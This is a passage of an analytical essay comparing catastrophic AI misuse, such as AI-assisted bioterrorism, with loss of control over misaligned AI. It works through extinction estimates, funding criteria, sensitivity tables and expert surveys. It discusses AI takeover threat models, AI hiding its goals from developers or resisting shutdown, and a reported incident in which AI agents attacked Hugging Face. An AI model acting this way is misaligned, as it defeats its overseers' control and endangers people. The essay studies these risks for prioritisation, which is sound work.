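A disease that killed everyone would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and outrun every countermeasure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that this is unlikely. But each of the worst traits already exists in some disease. Untreated rabies kills nearly all its victims, and the flu of 1918 reached almost every human community. Biotechnology might allow somebody to combine such traits. With no past cases to count, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction in several ways, shown here per century except for the survey:

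| Method | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Median answer in an informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk | 2% by 2100 |
| Research on dangerous flu viruses, through accident or misuse | 0.0002% to 0.008% |
| Extrapolation from terrorism | 0.014% |
| Extrapolation from war | 0.005% |

The terrorism estimate is based on a pattern in past attacks with chemical and biological weapons. The chance that an attack kills at least n people is roughly n^(−0.5), so an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. The chance that an attack kills at least five billion people is then about 14 in a million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and guess that one in ten attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which puts the yearly risk of extinction at 1.4 in a million.

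This extends the pattern far beyond the data, since most of the attacks killed no more than a handful of people. Changing the exponent from −0.5 to −0.6 would also make the estimate about nine times lower. The flu estimate depends even more on guesswork. It multiplies a yearly chance of a pandemic, between 0.016% and 0.8%, by a 1 in 10,000 chance that the pandemic would be an existential catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure somewhat arbitrary.

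They warn that the true risk could differ from all these figures by many orders of magnitude. The extrapolations also leave out technology that puts advanced bioweapons within many more people's reach, which they consider the main source of future danger. AI is an obvious candidate, and the historical data don't reflect it.

ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts their verdict, which he summarises as "extremely low", with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 (3.3%) for the coming century. They differ partly because of method. The experts in the survey gave 2%, which is close to Ord's figure, while the calculations from data gave results a hundred or more times smaller. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% for a permanent takeover by AI also rests on judgement, and there are no past takeovers to extrapolate from. The gap between his 5% and the 0.014% for bioterrorism therefore mostly reflects two ways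 of estimating, and it nearly disappears if we compare his figure with the 2% and 3.3% that also came from judgement.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to how Millett and Snyder-Beattie used these probabilities, not to the probabilities themselves. They supposed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk by 1%. Counting everyone who might live over the next million years, they estimated that this would cost between about 13 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved.

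Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that dangers other than pathogens also threaten those future people. If all dangers together carry a 20% risk of extinction in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, so preventing one cause of extinction saves far fewer lives than a million-year future would suggest. On this assumption, the cost per year of life saved, based on the terrorism and war estimates, rises from $18–50 to $7,100–20,000.

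He also corrects Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that the spending would reduce the risk in every future century, because people today have little influence over what happens thousands of years from now. If the money reduces only this century's risk, the cost rises to $35,000–100,000.

The same reasoning weakens the argument from permanence. A permanent loss of control is much worse than a terrible but temporary disaster largely because it takes away a long future. If something else is likely to end that future within a few centuries, there is less to lose. If the total risk were only 1% per century, humanity could expect about 99 more centuries, and permanence would matter a great deal. People who are very pessimistic about every danger therefore have less reason to put the permanent ones first, unless they think the overall risk will soon fall.

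### Do the two dangers converge?

People who worry most about loss of control often argue that misuse could cause extinction only with extremely powerful AI, which would be hard to control anyway. RAND's findings give this some support. If a cult orders an AI to kill everyone, and the AI carries on after the cult's own members have died, the attack begins as misuse but ends with nobody left who could call the AI off. Any plan that relies on AI to track down the last survivors must also end in loss of control.

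Weapons that spread by themselves are the main exception. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. They fear that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural predators to stop them. If that is right, a murderer would need AI that could help design and build the bacteria, but not AI that could outwit its developers. An AI can have the first ability without the second. Nielsen mentions AlphaFold, which is already better than the best scientists at some work on proteins, and nobody expects AlphaFold to resist being switched off.

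Whether misuse can end humanity's prospects without very powerful AI is therefore partly a question about biology. It depends on whether there is a weapon that could do this once released, without further help, and on how much intelligence it takes to find one. Nobody knows, and testing it would be foolish. For smaller catastrophes, the risks of misuse and loss of control do not converge. A pathogen could kill ten million people without being perfectly designed, and creating it would not require an AI that was hard to control.

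Even where both dangers would lead to the same outcome, one can be much more likely than the other. Misuse requires somebody who wants everyone dead to obtain the AI and get it to obey, while loss of control requires only that its developers give it the wrong goals and fail to contain it. Only a few organisations will have the first such systems, and very few people in those organisations will want to end the world. That is a reason to think loss of control would be more likely than misuse at that stage.

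Recovery might be harder too. Suppose 100 organisations run AI of this kind, and a cult gets hold of one system. If the other 99 are aligned, their owners can use them to detect the attack and develop treatments. If all 100 organisations trained their systems with the same flawed method, there may be no trustworthy AI to help. (The 99 defenders could still be too late against a fast-spreading germ, so this advantage depends on the offence-defence balance.)

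Nielsen thinks the distinction between misuse and loss of control gets too much attention. In his view, the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI would confer, whether people or machines use it, and he criticises the emphasis on alignment research for the same reason. He is right about the harm itself, since a virus is equally deadly whoever ordered it. But the likelihood of a release, and what would prevent it, still depend on whether the threat comes from a cultist or from the AI.

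Others conclude that ranking the two dangers is pointless if both could do irreversible harm, because humanity must then prevent both. That is good advice for a government with enough money to do so, but a funder who can pay for only one more research team still has to choose. The funder can't choose by comparing how long the harm would last, since extinction from either cause would be permanent.

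## By what criteria can the two be compared?

A funder choosing between the two risks should settle on criteria before looking at the estimates, because almost any answer has some criterion that supports it. The ISO 31000 guidelines, *Risk management* (2018), recommend setting criteria at the start of an assessment and revising them if necessary. They define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so the same danger can matter more to one organisation than to another. They recommend that each organisation decide for itself how to measure likelihood and consequences, allow for time, and treat risks that occur together or in sequence.

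### Likelihood and expected deaths

An example with invented numbers shows how much the criterion matters. Suppose misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would kill 5 million people in 99% of cases and all 8 billion in the other 1%. Suppose also that loss of control has a 1% chance of happening and would kill all 8 billion.

Misuse is ten times as likely as loss of control in this example. It is probably more likely in reality too, at least for catastrophes that kill about a million people in the next few years, because misuse needs less capable AI and only one of many attackers has to succeed. Likelihood is a sensible criterion for a hospital planner who has to be ready for the next disaster, but it treats a catastrophe that kills 5 million people the same as one that kills 8 billion.

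Expected loss is probability multiplied by harm. A misuse catastrophe in the example kills about 85 million people on average (0.99 × 5 million + 0.01 × 8 billion), so a 10% chance of one means about 8.5 million expected deaths. Loss of control means 80 million expected deaths, more than nine times as many. About 94% of the expected deaths from misuse come from the 1% of misuse catastrophes that kill everyone.

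Many organisations use a cruder method, a table that combines ratings for frequency and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) points out that little research has checked whether such tables improve decisions. If the top severity rating is "over a million deaths", misuse and loss of control both get it, and misuse ranks higher because it is more likely. The table hides the ninefold difference in expected deaths. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that rankings without numbers can make both errors, reversing the true order and concealing differences of several orders of magnitude.

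### Time horizon and future generations

A short time horizon favours ranking misuse higher. Suppose misuse has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year from now on, while loss of control is impossible for five years and then has a 2% chance each year. After five years, the total chance is about 5% for misuse and zero for loss of control. After ten years both are just under 10%, and after 20 years the chance is 18% for misuse and 26% for loss of control.

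Concern for future generations favours giving the higher rank to the danger more likely to end humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, judges the scale of a problem mainly by its significance for future generations. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* counts cutting the risk of extinction by 1% as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and very sensitive to how people value those who aren't yet born.

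In the example, this criterion adds little. Misuse has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone (1% of 10%) and loss of control has a 1% chance, so loss of control leads by ten to one. It led by nine to one on expected deaths, which already depended almost entirely on extinction.

Whether we count future generations affects the ranking more when humanity would survive one of the dangers. If misuse had a 10% chance of killing a billion people and no chance of killing everyone, it would cause 100 million expected deaths, more than the 80 million from loss of control. Someone who counts only people alive today would rank misuse higher, while someone who cares a lot about later generations would rank loss of control higher.

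### Tractability and neglectedness

A danger can be enormous and still be a poor use of the next million dollars. The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which 80,000 Hours presents under slightly different names, breaks the value of extra money into three factors:

- Importance is the good done by solving each percentage point of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources.
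- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from each extra dollar.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness is in the formula because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so every doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last. An extra $10 million would double a field that now gets $10 million but add only 1% to one that gets $1 billion.

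Suppose the same budget could cut the risk of misuse by a fifth or the risk of loss of control by a hundredth. Spending it on misuse would save 1.7 million lives in expectation (a fifth of 8.5 million), while spending it on loss of control would save 0.8 million (a hundredth of 80 million), so misuse again ranks higher. These reductions already reflect how much other money each field gets, so giving loss of control extra credit for being neglected would count the neglect twice.

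A twentyfold difference between the two fractions isn't extreme. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies by only two or three orders of magnitude between problems, less than importance or neglectedness does. But nobody has measured tractability for either risk. Spending plausibly achieves more against misuse, since governments already know how to screen DNA orders and stockpile masks, while researchers still don't know how to check a very capable AI's goals.

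Neglectedness is difficult to measure because much of the useful work has some other aim. Police forces and disease-monitoring programmes reduce the danger from misuse, but their spending is not labelled "AI". AI companies want their products to do what customers ask, which gives them a commercial reason to work on some control problems. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct work and then lowers the tractability score if others are already trying many of the promising approaches.

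The boundaries of a problem also affect its score, because a narrow problem often looks more promising than a broad one. The 80,000 Hours website lists "Loss of control" and "Engineered pandemics" among its core problems and "Catastrophic AI misuse" among its emerging priorities. A reader who compared only the two AI entries might leave out pandemics that AI could help someone cause, which are probably the main way misuse could kill a million people.

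### Which inputs matter most?

In the example, the chance of loss of control and the share of misuse catastrophes that kill everyone are both 1%. The table shows the effect of making each of these inputs, and the ordinary death toll from misuse, ten times smaller or larger.

| Input changed | Expected deaths: misuse | Expected deaths: loss of control | Lives saved by budget: misuse | Lives saved by budget: loss of control |
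|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 million | 80 million | 1.7 million | 0.8 million |
| Chance of loss of control is 0.1% | 8.5 million | 8 million | 1.7 million | 0.08 million |
| Chance of loss of control is 10% | 8.5 million | 800 million | 1.7 million | 8 million |
| 0.1% of misuse catastrophes kill everyone | 1.3 million | 80 million | 0.26 million | 0.8 million |
| 10% of misuse catastrophes kill everyone | 80.5 million | 80 million | 16 million | 0.8 million |
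| Ordinary misuse kills 500,000 | 8.0 million | 80 million | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| Ordinary misuse kills 50 million | 13 million | 80 million | 2.6 million | 0.8 million |

The ordinary death toll hardly affects the ranking, though it is the input for which we have the most evidence from past attacks and epidemics. Either of the 1% figures can reverse the ranking, and the evidence for both is very poor. The budget should go to loss of control if the chance of losing control is above about 2.1%, or if fewer than about one in 230 misuse catastrophes would kill everyone.

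How much the budget reduces each risk matters just as much. If it could cut the risk of loss of control by slightly more than 2%, instead of 1%, the funder should spend it on loss of control. Which attacks the budget prevents also matters. Suppose better safeguards stop a fifth of ordinary attacks but none of the attacks that would kill everyone, perhaps because the most dangerous attackers are experts who can get round them. Spending the budget on misuse then saves only about 99,000 lives, and spending it on loss of control saves about eight times as many. The most important thing to find out about a misuse project may therefore be whether it works against the most dangerous attackers.

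A funder who wants to save the most lives in expectation, but doesn't know the chance of loss of control to within a factor of ten, should use the average of the plausible figures rather than the middle one. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, the average is 3.7%. Spending the budget on loss of control would then save about 3 million lives in expectation, compared with 1.7 million for misuse, even though misuse is the better choice under two of the three figures. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in the Future Fund's essay contest, argues that averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. They do give a misleading picture of the world we probably live in, but the funder should still use the average because so many of the lives at stake are in the high-risk case.

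However, the problem may be harder to solve if the risk is high. If the budget cuts the risk by only a thousandth in the 10% case, the estimate of lives saved by working on loss of control falls back to about 0.56 million, and misuse ranks higher. The share of misuse catastrophes that kill everyone is also at least as uncertain, so anyone who takes the worst case seriously for loss of control has to do the same for misuse. If that share is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the estimate of lives saved by working on misuse rises to about 6 million.

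### Are the probabilities good enough to multiply?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are little more than guesses. An insurer can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can model how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. In one long forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%.

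A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one of whom always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. We would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing the first get the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore be excellent at predicting elections and still exaggerate the probability of rare disasters ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

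Data on smaller harms may not help either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about. Estimates of extreme misuse have the same problem, so this objection weakens both sides of the worked example.

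Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to governments using these numbers to justify policies such as restricting open-weight models. They think a state needs reasons it can explain to the people whose freedom it limits. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so a philanthropist could use the worked example even if a government shouldn't base a ban on it.

Their own conclusion, that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, also needs some estimate of the risk. A reader replied that nobody who distrusts the forecasts can be confident of that conclusion. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, but asked whether the policies should also do good if the risk were high. This seems right, since a policy that helps only when the risk is low isn't robust. *A case for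 nuanced risk assessment* is another reply, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus. One argument for such assessment is that published forecasts let people see who is consistently right about AI progress. That is a good reason to publish forecasts about progress, but it doesn't answer the point about rare disasters.

The probability of either catastrophe depends partly on how much people do to prevent it. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction might be small because people would probably try to deflect it, but they would still need to do so. Similarly, a low estimate for loss of control may already assume that somebody will do the work the funder is thinking of paying for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that risk managers separate the risk before protective measures from the risk that remains after them.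 Comparing misuse without safeguards to loss of control with them, or the reverse, would bias the ranking.

The calculation is still useful despite these criticisms, although it can't support a confident ranking based on a single set of numbers. A funder who chooses misuse in the example implicitly assumes that the chance of loss of control is below about 2.1%. It is easier to judge whether a probability is above or below 2.1% than to say exactly what it is, and if informed people disagree even about that, the funder learns that the choice is close. ISO recommends combining several techniques when severe events are too uncertain to quantify.

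### Evidence, limits or a mixed budget

Ranking the two by quality of evidence would currently put misuse higher. Investigators have documented many AI-assisted attacks by people with real motives, whereas Uuk and colleagues grade the experimental evidence for loss of control as only "weakly plausible". They advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with better evidence. But they warn against holding every risk to the same standard of proof, because risks with simple causes are easier to demonstrate.

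The evidence advantage of misuse is also smaller than it looks, because the documented attacks are mostly thefts and espionage. Ranking by evidence is a good way to decide what to regulate today, but in a comparison of worst cases it mostly ranks higher whichever risk causes minor damage first.

A second alternative is to set a limit on how much of each risk is tolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) looks at how other industries do this and finds that AI companies don't seem to limit the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. Instead, they define what is too dangerous to release by what a model can do, as with Anthropic's thresholds for help with biological weapons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also criticizes companies for using capability as a substitute for risk. Capability is easier to test, but it leaves out how many people would misuse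 a model and how well the safeguards would work.

Suppose a government decides to tolerate at most a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. In the example, misuse is at 100 times the limit and loss of control at ten times, so the government has to act on both. It doesn't need to rank them if it has the resources to do enough about each. Otherwise it still has to set priorities, and these depend on the limit it chose. With a separate limit of 0.001% for extinction, loss of control is at 1,000 times the limit and misuse at 100 times. Checking the risks against a limit also requires the same unreliable probabilities as ranking them.

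The third alternative is to spread the money. 80,000 Hours thinks a large group of people working together should most likely cover several problems, partly because the best opportunities in any one field run out. Suppose the first half of the budget would cut misuse risk by 15% and the second half by another 5%, while the same halves would cut loss-of-control risk by 0.7% and 0.3%. Splitting the money would then save about 1.83 million lives, compared with 1.7 million if it all went to preventing misuse. The gain is modest, but splitting also protects the funder against being badly wrong about one of the inputs. Splitting makes less sense for one researcher, who can't easily become an expert in both virology and AI alignment.

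### When the risks share causes

All these methods treat misuse and loss of control as separate, although competition between AI companies contributes to both. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the companies race recklessly. If they do, misuse has an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe and loss of control has a 1.9% chance. If they don't, the chances are 2% and 0.1%. The overall chances are still 10% and 1%, as in the original example.

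If the budget could lower the chance of a race from 50% to 48%, it would save about 3.2 million lives in expectation, nearly twice as many as spending it directly on misuse. A funder who ranked misuse first and then compared projects only by their effect on misuse would credit this project with saving only about 270,000 lives and reject it.

Ranking can also fail when two good projects overlap. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that working down a priority list doesn't reduce risk the most if the benefits of different projects are uncertain but correlated. For example, suppose two projects to screen customers would each save a million lives, and a disease-monitoring project would save 800,000. A funder who can afford two projects and works down the list will fund both screening projects. If both would catch the same attackers, the pair saves only a million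 lives. One screening project plus disease monitoring could save up to 1.8 million. Cox recommends choosing the best combination of projects instead of the projects with the highest individual scores.

This is a strong objection to ranking the two risks first and choosing projects afterwards. It is much weaker against comparing whole sets of projects by their total effect, since that effect can include shared causes and overlaps. Some work helps with both risks. Uuk and colleagues point out that tests of whether AI can persuade people or copy itself are also relevant to misuse. Other work hardly overlaps, such as training police to recognise someone planning a biological attack, or checking whether a model is hiding its goals from its developers.

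Some funders cannot act on a cause that both risks share. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, thought that only the people and institutions that govern AI could efficiently defuse a race, particularly between countries. If that is right, a small charity with no political influence still has to choose between narrower projects, and a rough ranking of the two risks may help. The charity should also subtract from a project's benefit any harm it does by increasing the other risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it plausible that many current alignment techniques increase the risk of misuse.

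## How do experts and institutions rank them?

Most experts who have compared the two risks directly worry more about misuse, at least over the next few years. Many people who warn about human extinction rank loss of control first. The two groups have mostly been answering different questions, so they disagree less than they seem to.

### The Delphi study

The most detailed comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts in 37 countries. The team used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

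To take part, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they estimated the probability of five levels of harm by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something the team considered comparable, such as a total surveillance state.

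The experts did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations took no new precautions against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they took practical, cost-effective ones. These are the average chances of catastrophe for five of the risks:

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
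| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

(The figure of 17% for misalignment comes from adding the reported fall of 8 points to the 9% that remained.)

The category closest to misuse is weapons and cyberattacks, and the one closest to loss of control is misalignment. Misuse therefore has a small lead, of about four points without new precautions and three with them. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so another sample of similar experts might well have put misalignment first. The two figures also come from different, though overlapping, groups. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment, and specialists may worry more about their own subject.

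Another question avoids that problem because all the experts, whatever their specialism, could choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of them picked, and misalignment was not in the top five. That is fairly good evidence that the panel as a whole ranked misuse higher, especially as it contained more specialists in misalignment than in weapons. But the experts answered at least seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One expert, who commented that AI tools weren't yet advanced enough to create their own goals, might put it differently now.

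The team warns against using the second column of figures to decide where money would do most good. In the experts' estimates, precautions cut the chance of catastrophe by nine points for weapons and cyberattacks and by eight for misalignment, which suggests they thought the two about equally tractable. But higher ratings had more room to fall, and the description of the precautions was so brief that experts may have imagined quite different policies. The team also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

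### Overlapping categories and a loose threshold

Dangerous capabilities, the category at the top of the table, can't be counted as only misuse or only loss of control because it includes both. It covers AI with abilities such as deception, weapons design, hacking and copying itself, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or a malfunction. The team puts harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, and harm that could come about in any of these ways under dangerous capabilities. It accepts that an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

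How we divide this category could decide the ranking. Suppose, unrealistically, that it doesn't overlap with the others, so we can add its 21.5 points to theirs. If half of them belong to misuse and half to loss of control, misuse keeps its four-point lead. If more than about 60% belong to loss of control, loss of control comes first. The experts' answers don't show what the right share is.

The other two categories are also only approximate matches. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes national programmes to build autonomous weapons, which don't depend on broad access to AI. Some of what people mean by loss of control falls under the categories for loss of human agency and for interactions between many AI agents, rather than under misalignment.

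The threshold creates a bigger difficulty, because a financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe and cyberattacks could plausibly cause one without killing anyone. The team originally set the figure at $10 billion and raised it partly because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. It acknowledges that experts may have concentrated on whichever type of harm was easiest to quantify. The 21% chance is therefore an upper limit on the experts' estimate for a million deaths from weapons and cyberattacks, which may have been far lower. The same applies to misalignment, but probably less strongly, since people have much more experience of putting a price on cybercrime.

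All of the probabilities look too high. Even with precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. One of these risks is that AI works less well for some groups of people than for others, which is a serious problem but unlikely to cause a million deaths or the equivalent within five years. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance for each would mean about a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe, though the team rightly warns against combining the figures this way because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The experts may have been reluctant to give any risk a very low number.

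The team compared its results with those from forecasting platforms and found them consistent "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, because 2% and 20% are within an order of magnitude of each other. The Metaculus question the team cites also has a very different threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

Exaggeration affects the ranking only if it is greater for one risk than for the other. If the experts overstated every risk eightfold, the true figures would be about 2.6% for weapons and cyberattacks and 2.1% for misalignment, in the same order. But the team reports more disagreement about misalignment than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. One group of experts thought misalignment could be "rapidly catastrophic", while others considered it implausible with current types of AI. The 17% average does not show this division, and few experts may have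 believed a figure close to it.

### Larger disasters and a longer horizon

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023, considered much larger disasters over a much longer period and tried to persuade each other. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe short of extinction was 800 million deaths, about a tenth of the world's population. It also produced the estimates mentioned earlier for extinction by AI by 2100, which were 3% from the median AI expert and 0.38% from the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions).

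According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is about 60 times the top of that range.

A rough calculation suggests the death threshold could explain much of this gap. If the n^(−0.5) pattern that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for chemical and biological attacks held here, raising the threshold from one million to 800 million deaths would make a catastrophe about 28 times less likely, reducing the 21% to about 0.74%. That is still twice the top of the tournament range. The rest of the gap could come from the Delphi study's financial threshold and from superforecasters' greater scepticism.

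The higher threshold could also reverse the order of the two risks. Suppose misuse follows this pattern, while one in ten misalignment catastrophes kills more than 800 million people because the AI keeps working against the survivors. The chance of such a disaster by 2030 would then be 0.74% from misuse and 1.7% from misalignment. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but any share above about one in 23 would reverse the order. Someone could therefore accept every number in the Delphi table and still rank loss of control first for the worst disasters.

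The later end date also tends to push loss of control higher in the ranking, because the Delphi study's five-year period may end before any AI can escape human control.

The 3% and 0.38% figures don't show how the tournament's forecasters would have ranked misuse against loss of control. A forecaster who imagined a cult using AI to design a plague could have counted this as extinction caused by AI, and so could one who imagined AI seizing power for itself. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked a similar question in the spring of 2026. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published by Insider.gr, describes it as a question about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. Forecasters could answer that question without indicating whether they blame people or the AI. To rank the two risks, they would need to estimate each cause separately, with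 the same threshold and end date.

### What AI researchers worry about

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. The project is led by Katja Grace, whose objections to the takeover argument were discussed earlier. Its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. In one set of questions, researchers said how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years, which comes close to comparing misuse with loss of control.

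Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that about 70% of surveyed researchers thought dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. The most common concern was the spread of false information, at 83%.

This gap of more than 20 points is much wider than the one in the Delphi study. But "concern" could mean that a scenario is likely, that it would be terrible, or that people should do more about it. The percentages also don't measure how worried the researchers are. If everyone in the 46% was extremely concerned and most of the 70% were only substantially concerned, the researchers as a group could consider badly set goals the more serious problem.

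The same researchers' median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Not all of this 10% should be attributed to loss of control, because the question didn't specify how AI would cause the disaster, and some researchers may have been thinking of terrorists using AI.

Concern about misuse was already high in 2023, when AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers. VentureBeat reported that dangerous groups making powerful tools was among the scenarios that drew substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts found that at least a third of participants were this concerned about each of its eleven scenarios. The greater concern about misuse therefore isn't just a reaction to the AI-assisted cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026. Neither survey can show what researchers thought of the attack on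 Hugging Face, because both were conducted before it.

After that attack, the news site Cybernews ran a small poll of 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Most still saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But about 64% also thought it very or somewhat plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 8% found this completely implausible. Many of these researchers evidently take loss of control seriously without ranking it first.

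The wording of a question can change the answers a great deal. In the survey from December 2024, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. These should be roughly the same event, yet the answers are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such framing effects as a well-known weakness of expert surveys. An engineered virus is easier to picture than a badly set goal, which could explain some of the gap in concern. A fairer comparison would describe both disasters in equal detail, with the same number of deaths.

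### Who answers

AI Impacts sent its invitation to 19,874 email addresses and received responses from only about 10% of them. If 30% of the invited researchers thought badly set AI goals deserved substantial concern, and 15% of them responded but only 8% of the others did, about 45% of the responses would come from worried researchers, almost exactly the share in the survey. A modest difference in response rates could therefore exaggerate concern by half.

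This kind of selection would make misuse's lead look smaller than it is. People who already worry about AI escaping human control seem the most likely to answer a long survey about the future of AI. If so, the true share worried about badly set goals is below 46%, and the share worried about dangerous groups may be closer to what the survey found. This is a guess, though, and in 2023 most of the groups AI Impacts compared responded at similar rates.

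The shortage of researchers from leading AI companies might bias the results in the opposite direction. AI Impacts thinks its survey has too few of them, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences it samples from. The Delphi panel had only nine members from such companies, about 4% of those who named an employer. Both surveys therefore mostly leave out the people who see the newest systems first, including those best placed to know how often the systems misbehave in testing.

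People who choose to attend an event about extinction are a more extreme case. Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at roughly 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes this difference partly to who chose to attend. The questions also differed slightly, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

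The Delphi panel probably lies between the two. Its members have relevant experience, but some volunteered through a public form or joined on colleagues' recommendations, and people who spend their careers on AI risk are likely to think it is large. Surveys of broader groups give a different impression. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is consistent with a median estimate of 10%, since a person can believe in a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still think more often about fake videos or jobs.

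Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre, also asked experts for written answers about AI's effects by 2040. The centre reports that a large share of them said they worried less that AI would "go rogue" than that it would magnify harm from greedy companies, criminals and autocratic governments. It calls the exercise non-scientific, so the answers are more useful for the experts' reasons than for percentages.

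### The 80,000 Hours list

80,000 Hours seems to rank loss of control above misuse, since it counts loss of control as a core problem and catastrophic AI misuse only as an emerging priority. That order fits its concern for future generations.

80,000 Hours lists engineered pandemics as a core problem separate from catastrophic AI misuse, and its *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* explains that advances in biotechnology and AI could enable new kinds of biological weapons. The misuse entry also mentions pathogens, but it mainly adds cyberattacks, surveillance and other weapons. The list therefore doesn't rank loss of control above AI-assisted bioterrorism.

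80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration as a core problem but gradual disempowerment as only an emerging priority. It therefore ranks a takeover by misaligned AI above a slow loss of influence, and a seizure of power by a few people above most attacks that many people could carry out. The list ranks specific kinds of disaster more clearly than it ranks risks from people against risks from machines.

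Its general case for working on AI does lean towards loss of control. It says AI poses a greater risk than anything else it has investigated, and compares building very powerful AI to creating a smarter species that we can't control and "hoping it treats us well forever". It also thinks the attack on Hugging Face may be the most important early warning so far.

The 80,000 Hours list is career advice for individuals, so it partly reflects where the organization thinks more people are needed. A young researcher might sensibly follow it into work on misaligned AI, while a health ministry with the same beliefs might spend its budget on vaccines. People who seek the organization's advice have often already decided to help future generations, and those who care mainly about the next ten years may reasonably disagree with the list's order.

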